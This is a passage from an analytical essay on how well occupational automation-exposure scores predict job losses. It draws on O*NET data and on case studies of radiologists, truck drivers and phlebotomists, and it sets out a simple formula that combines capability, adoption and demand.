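Handel also compared the employment record with the best-known headline figure, a loss of 47 percent of jobs in 20 years. That would mean losing roughly a quarter of jobs each decade (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56). Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

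The bureau's largest errors in the table were for surgeons, telemarketers and programmers, whose numbers all fell far below its projections. These errors matter because researchers sometimes check new indices against the bureau's latest projections. Anthropic found that each 10 points of observed exposure, its measure based on records of Claude's use, was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth from 2024 to 2034. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* similarly links AI-susceptible tasks with projections for 2023 to 2033. Such agreement shows that two sets of forecasters think alike, but it can't confirm that either is right.

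### The features that tracked automation

Employment is an indirect test of the indices because it depends on much besides automation. O*NET also collects direct reports of how automated each job is, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) analysed 1,505 of these reports, covering 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in reported automation. The 25 best predictors among O*NET's other job features explained about 55 percent, and adding the vulnerability scores explained little more.

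The job features that best predicted automation are mostly signs of old-fashioned machinery. Hanson names two in his Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*: whether equipment sets the pace of work, which was the strongest predictor, and how important repeating the same tasks is. This supports the idea that finger dexterity looked like a sign of automation in 2003 because many dexterous jobs were repetitive. Scholl and Hanson found no change in the best predictors over the 20 years, and Hanson added in May 2025 that five more years of data made little difference.

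The 55 percent probably overstates how well anyone could predict automation. Workers rate automation, pace and repetition on the same O*NET questionnaire. Someone who feels tied to a machine may rate all three highly, so some of the correlation reflects how individual workers perceive their jobs.

Workers' standards for what counts as automated may also change. In *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that automation could have risen greatly without showing up in the ratings if people came to expect more of it. Sampson found signs of this in *Predicting Job Automation*. Of 397 jobs that O*NET had updated since 2016, workers rated 243 as less automated than in 2011 and 151 as more automated. It seems unlikely that most jobs lost machinery over that decade, and a cashier who has always used a scanner may not think of it as automation.

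Small samples make the ratings of single jobs unreliable too. O*NET surveyed about 32 people per job. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 (an invented figure), each average would have a standard error of 0.21, and the change between two surveys would have a standard error of 0.30. Sampson found an average fall of 0.12, and a change of that size in any one job's rating would be mostly noise.

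With these limits, Scholl and Hanson found that jobs that became more automated did not on average lose employment or pay, and that pay and employment tended to move in the same direction. That pattern points to changes in demand from customers and employers, because if workers had become scarce in some jobs, pay there would have risen while employment fell. The result is evidence against large, general job losses from automation before 2019. It gives little evidence about particular groups, such as jobs that use robots, where Hanson allows that there may be effects.

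### Reaching, handling and the spread of robots

An old measure of handwork had its strongest success in Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels's *Robots at Work* (2018), which studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effects of robots from other reasons industries grow or shrink, they used the old Dictionary of Occupational Titles, among other methods, to calculate how much reaching and handling each industry's jobs had required in 1980, relative to other physical demands. Industries that scored high went on to install more robots.

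The dictionary's analysts watched people work well before most of these robots existed, so they could not have adjusted their ratings to fit the outcome. Graetz and Michaels did have some hindsight, since they chose reaching and handling from a longer list of physical demands after seeing what robots were good at. The 1980 date suggests the rating came from the 1977 edition, which did not yet rate feeling separately from reaching and handling, so a worker who lifted parts from a bin could have had the same rating as one who felt cloth for flaws.

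Predicting where robots go turned out to be different from predicting job losses. Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of work done by the least skilled workers fell. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets instead, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. A factory that automates may become more productive and remain part of a growing industry while its town still loses jobs.

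### Radiologists

Radiology is the usual example of a job that depends on sight. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern image recognition, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Handel also lists reading radiological images among the tasks that writers on automation had come to think machines could do. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, gave physicians and surgeons, the category that includes radiologists, a 0.004 probability of automation.

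Employers still want more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015.

The software did improve, and Hinton was more accurate about the visual task than about the job. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms had 44 percent fewer images to read and found more cancers than those who followed the usual practice of having two people read every image.

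Part of the reason is that reading scans takes up only some of a radiologist's day. Radiologists in Vancouver spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images, according to a time study published in 2013. The rest included supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. If software halved the reading time, it would free 18 percent of the day. The same staff could then serve 22 percent more patients (1 / 0.82), if their other work grew in proportion. If demand grew by 2 percent a year, it would use up that extra capacity in about ten years.

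Frey and Osborne's low automation probability for doctors proved right for radiologists, but for a doubtful reason. Their method scored doctors as safe largely because of social and creative ratings, which doesn't fit well with a radiologist who rarely meets patients. The forecast held because the job includes work besides reading images, demand grew, and hospitals and regulators still expect a doctor to sign the report. If regulators stopped requiring a signature for normal chest X-rays, the forecast could fail even if the social ratings stayed the same.

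### Drivers

Driving combines sight with continuous control of a vehicle, and the indices have rated it highly automatable for years. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne wrote that machines would soon take over truck driving but not persuasion. They gave heavy truck drivers a 0.79 probability of automation and taxi drivers 0.89. Nearly every truck still has a driver, although chatbots have since out-argued champion debaters in writing.

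The number of heavy truck drivers in the United States rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 2.03 million in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then projected 2.06 million for 2029, but the count had already reached about 2.2 million by 2024. Anyone who used the 2013 probabilities to advise a young driver against the job would so far have been wrong for more than a decade. In spring 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in a few driverless trucks.

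The indices may still turn out to be right. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* describes a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would be able to do all of a truck driver's tasks in about ten years. That would be around 2032, near the end of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two." A probability without a date can't settle whether the indices were right, and it doesn't tell a driver planning a career when the work might be automated.

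Estimates of the jobs at stake also depend on which drivers are counted. Handel points out that some writers counted all three million truck drivers and driver-salespeople as vulnerable to self-driving trucks. That figure includes people who drive cement mixers or make deliveries, although the technology is best suited to long motorway journeys. Many drivers also load and secure goods and deal with customers, and someone would still have to do those tasks if the truck drove itself.

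Taxi driving should offer an earlier test, because driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in a few American cities. Researchers could compare drivers' hours and earnings in those cities with those in similar cities that have no such service. National figures would hardly show an effect yet, and they also reflect the growth of ride-hailing apps, which brought many more people into driving for pay after 2013.

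### Desk jobs compared with kitchens and workshops

Manual workers are a convenient comparison group in studies of chatbots because their exposure is low. Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates hardly changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point.

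Several things other than AI can change that gap. The pandemic raised unemployment much more among people who worked in person, and restaurants hired heavily once the pandemic eased, so a comparison starting in 2021 would have measured part of that recovery. The exposed workers also earned 47 percent more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a postgraduate degree, so higher interest rates or a slump at technology companies would affect the two groups differently.

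The comparison group has another problem, which will grow as robots improve. Suppose chatbots raised unemployment among desk workers from 3 to 4 percent, while kitchen robots raised it among cooks and dishwashers from 5 to 6 percent. The gap between the two groups would stay at 2 points, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that AI had no effect.

Wages also complicate the comparison. An employer who can't find cooks may raise pay, which attracts workers but also makes a kitchen robot a better investment. Rising wages in hands-on jobs can therefore look like a sign that the jobs are safe from automation, even though they increase the incentive to automate.

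The clearest disagreement concerns young workers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6 to 16 percent in exposed occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of these young workers was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Anthropic's survey data partly support these findings. The rate at which people of that age started jobs in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 percent compared with 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Their rate of entry into jobs with no exposure held steady at about 2 percent a month, and workers over 25 showed no similar drop.

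Sceptics also have some support. Yale's Budget Lab had found no unusual shifts in the mix of occupations as of October 2025. Anthropic itself lists other explanations for the fall in hiring. Young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to college. The unemployment rate of young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but it leaves out people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

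Even if AI caused the drop, the drop would show only that desk work became harder to enter. Steady hiring in kitchens and workshops fits the low chatbot scores of those jobs. It isn't evidence that touch or dexterity protected workers, because employers could not buy a machine to do the work at a competitive price.

### Whether jobs need different abilities now

Jobs can also change without disappearing. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, used O*NET to measure how the requirements of American occupations changed between 2011 and 2025. For each ability, skill and field of knowledge, they multiplied the level an occupation needs by its importance to the occupation, and took the difference between the two years. They compared these changes with two measures of progress in AI, one based on language models' test scores and the other on the volume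 of research and news.

Within occupations, requirements rose more, or fell less, for the capabilities most exposed to AI, including speech recognition, which O*NET counts as a sensory ability. The relation was close to zero or negative for physical abilities. But total requirements fell more in occupations with more overall exposure, which Cantarella and colleagues interpret as a sign that jobs are becoming more specialized.

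The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks. With the level ratings alone, the relation with language-model scores fell by more than half and the relation with research and news vanished, so the result depends mostly on changes in how important the analysts thought each requirement was. Also, the language models' test scores begin in 2023, but O*NET updates most occupations only about once a decade, so many of the ratings changed before those models existed.

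The measure based on research and news is especially hard to trust for physical work. It ranked stamina as the capability most exposed to AI, which Cantarella and colleagues attribute to growing interest in robots. But their search for articles about stamina also accepted any AI publication containing "sustained performance", a phrase that could describe a computer chip. Their search for manual dexterity was more sensible and included articles that mention manipulating objects.

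These figures also can't show a change in the use of touch. If phlebotomists had begun to rely on vein scanners after 2011 and felt for veins less often, at most the ratings for near vision or dexterity would have changed.

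## What the scores can contribute to forecasts of job loss

Frey and Osborne's probabilities left out dates, prices and customers, which is one reason they have so far misjudged truck drivers. A forecast of job loss needs all of these, and a short formula shows where they come in:

N = 100 × (1 − *a* × *u*) × *q*

N is the number of workers an occupation will need for every 100 it has now. *a* is the share of working hours that machines can take over, *u* is the share of the work done where employers use the machines, and *q* is the amount of work customers buy compared with today.

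An exposure score is at best an estimate of *a* on the date it was made, and *a* rises as machines improve. Prices, regulation and clients' willingness to deal with a machine determine *u*, and *q* depends on how customers respond if the work gets cheaper. The formula also assumes that an employer who automates some hours can cut the same number of hours from the payroll. Whether that is possible depends on how the job's tasks fit together.

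### One score, several forecasts

Suppose machines can do 60 percent of the hours in a job and the other 40 percent needs touch. If the tasks can be separated, the employer automates the 60 percent and assigns the touch work to fewer people. A blood-test centre with ten staff might keep four, who only find veins and insert needles. If every employer does this and customers buy as much as before, the occupation needs 40 workers for every 100 it had.

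A clinic with one phlebotomist can't cut staff in the same way unless it shares that person with other clinics. If 50 of the 100 workers are in such clinics and keep their jobs, and only 20 of the other 50 are still needed, the occupation needs 70 workers.

The tasks may also be inseparable. If a ten-minute appointment needs the worker's hands for four minutes, those minutes may be spread throughout it. A machine that does the other six minutes of work then gives the worker only breaks too short to see another patient, so the occupation still needs all 100 workers.

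Rising demand can offset the loss of hours even where tasks are separable. Suppose an hour of machine time costs a quarter of an hour's wages, and wages make up the whole price. The new price *p*, as a share of the old one, is

*p* = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55

Economists describe how customers respond to a price change with an elasticity, ε. In the simplest version, *q* = *p*^(−ε), where *p* is the new price and *q* is the new quantity bought, each as a multiple of its old level. If the price falls to 0.55 times its old level and the elasticity is 1, customers keep spending the same amount, so they buy 1.82 times as much. With an elasticity of 2, they buy 3.31 times as much.

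| Assumption | Workers needed per 100 today |
|---|---|
| Separable tasks, same sales | 40 |
| Separable tasks, but half the workers are in one-person workplaces | 70 |
| Inseparable tasks, same sales | 100 |
| Separable tasks, elasticity of 1 | 73 |
| Separable tasks, elasticity of 2 | 132 |

The exposure score is 60 percent in every row. If wages are the entire price, employment grows when the elasticity is above about 1.5. If wages are half of the price, automation lowers the price by only 22.5 percent, and the elasticity would have to exceed 3.6. Few services are likely to have customers that responsive. Patients don't have more blood taken because it is cheaper, though doctors might order somewhat more tests. Online shoppers probably respond more, as the growth in freight and stock movers suggests.

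All five rows assume that every employer adopts the machines. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Yang Yu and co-authors, who found that only 11 percent of the large companies in the S&P 500 index had integrated AI deeply. If robots had spread that far in this occupation, with separable tasks and unchanged sales, it would need

100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.11) ≈ 93

workers instead of 40. The 11 percent describes AI in general, so it is only an example of how slowly adoption can follow capability.

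### When a robot costs less than a worker

Prices are the easiest of these factors to extrapolate, but the result depends heavily on the rate of decline. For robots that cost five times as much as the worker, like the welder's, the wait at a yearly price fall of *d* is

*t* = ln 5 / −ln(1 − *d*)

years, as long as wages don't change. The same method can be applied to Anthropic's 40-year projection for 10 percent of job tasks, because faster declines would bring prices down to the same level sooner.

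| Yearly fall in price | Years until a robot at five times the cost matches the worker | Years until robots are cheaper for 10 percent of tasks | Physical work robots could do when the fivefold gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 53 | 40 | 91% |
| 10% | 15 | 12 | 81% |
| 20% | 7 | 5 | 78% |

The last column starts from today's 74 percent and assumes that each year robots gain about 2 percent of the physical work they can't yet do. At that pace, they would take 34 years to become able to do half of the physical work they can't do now. If prices fall more slowly than about 5 percent a year, a robot that starts at five times the worker's cost will typically be held back longer by its price than by its abilities. If prices fall faster, employers could afford the robots before the robots could do the work, and touch would matter more to the forecast than cost.

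Nobody knows which rate of price decline to use for robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers mass production of AI-guided robots and uses solar panels as a guide, since their price fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would cut their cost by about 97.5 percent. A fivefold cost gap would close after 7.2 doublings, when cumulative production reached about 150 times today's level. Prices would fall by about 3 percent a year if cumulative production doubled every seven years, and by about 10 percent if it doubled every two years. The date when the gap closes therefore depends on how quickly factories expand, which can't be inferred from past prices.

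Set-up costs may not fall at all. Li and colleagues based their engineering costs for machine vision on an IBM project, and raised its building cost from $1.765 million to about $2.14 million to reflect the growth in technical workers' pay between 2018 and 2024. Suppose engineers' time made up half the cost of the robot, which costs five times as much as the worker, and engineers' pay rose as fast as the worker's. Set-up alone would then always cost 2.5 times as much as the worker, so the robot would cost more even if its hardware were free. It could match the worker's cost only if set-up took fewer hours of skilled work, which is possible, since Claude programmed a robot dog in minutes when people had needed hours.

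The starting ratio also varies with the amount of work the robot has to cover. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of how robots learn assembly work that involves contact, prices a complete one-arm system at about $60,000. Running 24 hours a day, the arm does about 75 percent of what a person does in an eight-hour shift, so it works at about a quarter of human speed. The study's figure for electricity, about $800 over the robot's lifetime, implies roughly 20,000 hours of use, so the system costs about $3 an hour, or about $12 for each hour of a person's work it matches.

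That is less than many factory workers in rich countries cost their employers, although the estimate seems to leave out the engineers who set up the system. The welder's fivefold ratio is much higher because it includes the side tasks. Opening hours also matter, because a workplace that runs one shift a day would need four of these arms, at $240,000, to replace one assembler.

Other forecasts are much shorter than Anthropic's 40 years. *Economists Warn*, an article in eWeek, reports an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that about one in five American jobs is highly vulnerable to automation over the next 20 years, and that about 60 percent of jobs in transport and logistics are open to automation. Oxford Economics asked whether commercially viable technology could do most or all of a job's tasks, while Anthropic asked whether a robot would cost less than a person for each task.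 Both estimates could be right, because a technology can be viable for some buyers long before it costs less than the average worker.

### How a touch score can mislead

A job can look safe today because robots cannot yet do the work that needs touch. In the job where 40 percent of the hours need touch, suppose better sensors let robots take over half of those hours. If the tasks are separable, the number of workers falls from 40 to 20, so a modest gain in capability removes half of the remaining jobs. If they are inseparable, the occupation keeps all 100 workers until robots can do the last of the touch work, and then it could lose them quickly. A low exposure score could be accurate for years without indicating that such a loss was coming.

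The need for touch could also stop protecting a job from automation even if no robot can feel, for instance if ultrasound could reliably locate every vein that workers now find by touch. The relevant question for a forecast is whether any machine can get the information the worker now gets by touch.

Frey and Osborne expected problems with perception and handling to protect medium-risk occupations for a while, but those occupations may have been less safe than they expected. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares their probabilities with employment from 2019 to 2024. A Chicago Fed presentation of the figures shows that medium-risk occupations shrank by 6.3 percent on average, compared with 2.6 percent for high-risk ones. The pandemic fell in the middle of that period, so robots may have had little to do with these declines.

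An index can also overstate the risk of job loss when it uses dexterity ratings in place of ratings for touch. An assembler who places identical parts by eye and a dentist who feels for the edge of a cavity can have similar ratings for finger dexterity, and the MIT robot index counts both ratings towards exposure. A student who took the dentist's high score as a forecast might needlessly choose another career. An index that treated dexterity as an obstacle to machines would instead understate the assembler's exposure. Adding a rating for touch would distinguish the two jobs in either kind of index.

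### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses exposure scores mainly to choose which occupations to study for its employment projections. According to its slides on the projections, staff chose them with the Felten index, which they later updated with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. They then researched how AI might change the number of people each industry employs in those occupations, considering higher productivity, the replacement of labour by machines, and growth in demand for jobs that support AI. Because the projections otherwise extend past trends, staff had to add the effects of AI by hand, and they did so conservatively.

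In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also began publishing ratings of occupations' exposure to AI, releasing *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) with its projections for 2025 to 2035. According to TechInformed, the bureau combined five measures from outside researchers. Three compare what AI can do with the tasks or abilities in each occupation, and two use records of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The bureau sorted occupations into four levels of exposure and placed 206 at the highest, including web developers and customer service representatives.

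The categories compare occupations by how much of their work AI can help with or complete. They don't identify the jobs that will disappear, and the bureau regards the effect on employment as highly uncertain. Because the categories are relative, they would stay the same if the amount of work AI can help with or complete doubled in every occupation.

The first results for flagged occupations are weak evidence on whether the scores predict job loss. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations the bureau had earlier flagged as exposed lost 0.2 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. California's Employment Development Department plans to combine exposure measures like the new categories with the state's own employment data to monitor the labour market. That seems a better use of the categories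 than prediction, because the agency would learn which occupations to check first and still rely on actual employment.

### Sixteen proposed indices for O*NET

O*NET may eventually publish AI scores too. Putka and colleagues recommend that its managers consider 16 indices, in four groups of four. The first group covers knowledge and skills, such as whether AI has the level of a skill that an occupation requires. The second covers tasks. The third covers what psychologists call contextual performance, which means useful behaviour outside the task list, such as helping colleagues or mentoring new staff. The fourth covers the job as a whole, and two of its indices use job advertisements. The indices in the last three groups come in pairs, one for automation and one for augmentation.

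Several proposals would have language models rate an occupation as a whole, so that the ratings can reflect how its tasks depend on one another. A rating of the whole blood draw could in principle reflect that the draw can't go ahead without somebody to find the vein. But O*NET's description would have to mention this, or the model would need the information from another source.

Putka and colleagues' proposal has no index for abilities. They leave out lasting personal traits because, in the model of job performance they use, these affect the work only through knowledge, skill and motivation. Social perceptiveness is an O*NET skill and would presumably get an AI rating in each occupation, while near vision and finger dexterity, which are abilities, would not. Touch would also go unrated if O*NET added it as an ability. This reasoning is sensible for human workers, nearly all of whom have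 a sense of touch, but it fails for robots because a machine could have all the information in a phlebotomy textbook and still be unable to feel a vein.

Putka and colleagues are cautious about the sources that most existing indices use. They note that few experts know both the job and the technology, and that expert ratings for more than 800 occupations would be slow and expensive to keep up to date. Records of chatbot use, they add, cover only a narrow part of what AI can do at work. They therefore suggest prompting each of several language models repeatedly and using the disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty.

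Using language models for the ratings would make updates easier, but the ratings would also reflect gaps that the models share. This problem is greatest for contextual performance, because O*NET has no list of such behaviours and the models would write the list before rating it. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect these behaviours much less than tasks, and infer that earlier research may have overstated how far AI can automate jobs. Having AI rate behaviours that AI proposed would be a poor test of that expectation. The review also does not explain how a user should combine 16 numbers into one decision.

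### Repairs to the scores

The cheapest fix would be to split O*NET's question about using the hands to "handle, control, or feel" objects into three, and to add one about how often workers learn something by touch that they couldn't learn by looking. Analysts could then rate the level of touch each job requires on the usual scale, with anchors such as noticing that a lid has closed, finding a burr on a metal edge, and choosing between two deep veins. Since O*NET takes about a decade to update every occupation, the Labor Department would do better to ask the new questions about every occupation at once. Until it does, researchers could match the 1991 ratings of feeling to today's occupations, although many of those jobs have changed.

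The Occupational Requirements Survey could supply the hours for the formula. It reports how many workers in an occupation do a given activity and for how much of the day, which is closer to the required input than an average rating of importance. For example, the time barbers spend on fine manipulation is roughly the most they could spend feeling with their fingertips. A survey question about touch itself would give a more exact figure and would also help the Social Security Administration decide disability claims.

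Every score needs a date for each of its inputs, because a number published in 2026 may combine a job description from 2018 with robot tests from 2025 and prices from 2022. *Research on AI and the labor market*, from the think tank Brookings, notes that some clerical jobs rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure, and that the rankings may change with AI's abilities, its costs and social norms. Putka and colleagues recommend keeping old scores so that users can see how an occupation's rating changes. For robots, dated tests of particular tasks, such as Epoch AI's, would be a better input than a general opinion about dexterity if somebody repeats them, since a table from February 2026 was already partly out of date by November.

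Separate scores for sight, touch and work with people would show what a single average hides, such as whether machines can do every part of a job halfway or half of the parts completely. Gao and Huang (2026) found a similar problem in existing scores when they split 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small actions and grouped them by meaning. Physical work with tools and planning-and-design work had scores at opposite extremes. In GPT-4's ratings, a random action from the higher-scoring of these two groups would outscore a random action from the other about 95 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

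Even Gao and Huang's groups are too coarse to isolate touch, since physical work with tools includes both tightening a bolt by eye and feeling whether its thread has caught. The separate score for work with people should cover only what machines can do. Clients' refusal to deal with a machine belongs in *u*, so that a change in attitudes can alter the forecast without anyone rating the technology again.

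Published ranges should reflect assumptions about bundling and demand as well as disagreement between raters, or they will be far too narrow. Suppose three language models estimate that machines can do 50, 60 and 70 percent of a job's hours. If the tasks are separable and sales don't change, the occupation would need between 30 and 50 of its 100 workers. In the earlier table, varying those assumptions gave results from 40 to 132 workers, even with the rating fixed at 60 percent.

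A job-loss forecast based on these scores could be too high or too low overall. Sartor and colleagues cite a study by Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson, who found that language models can put items in the same order as people do while getting the level of the scores wrong. Sartor and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own survey and advise reading their robot index only as a ranking. A ranking is enough to decide which occupations to study first, but the formula for forecasting job loss also needs the level to be right.

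A forecaster could publish the low, middle and high values of *a*, *u* and *q* along with the final range. If the number of phlebotomists in 2036 fell outside that range, researchers could check whether the forecaster had misjudged the machines, how many clinics would buy them or the demand for blood tests.
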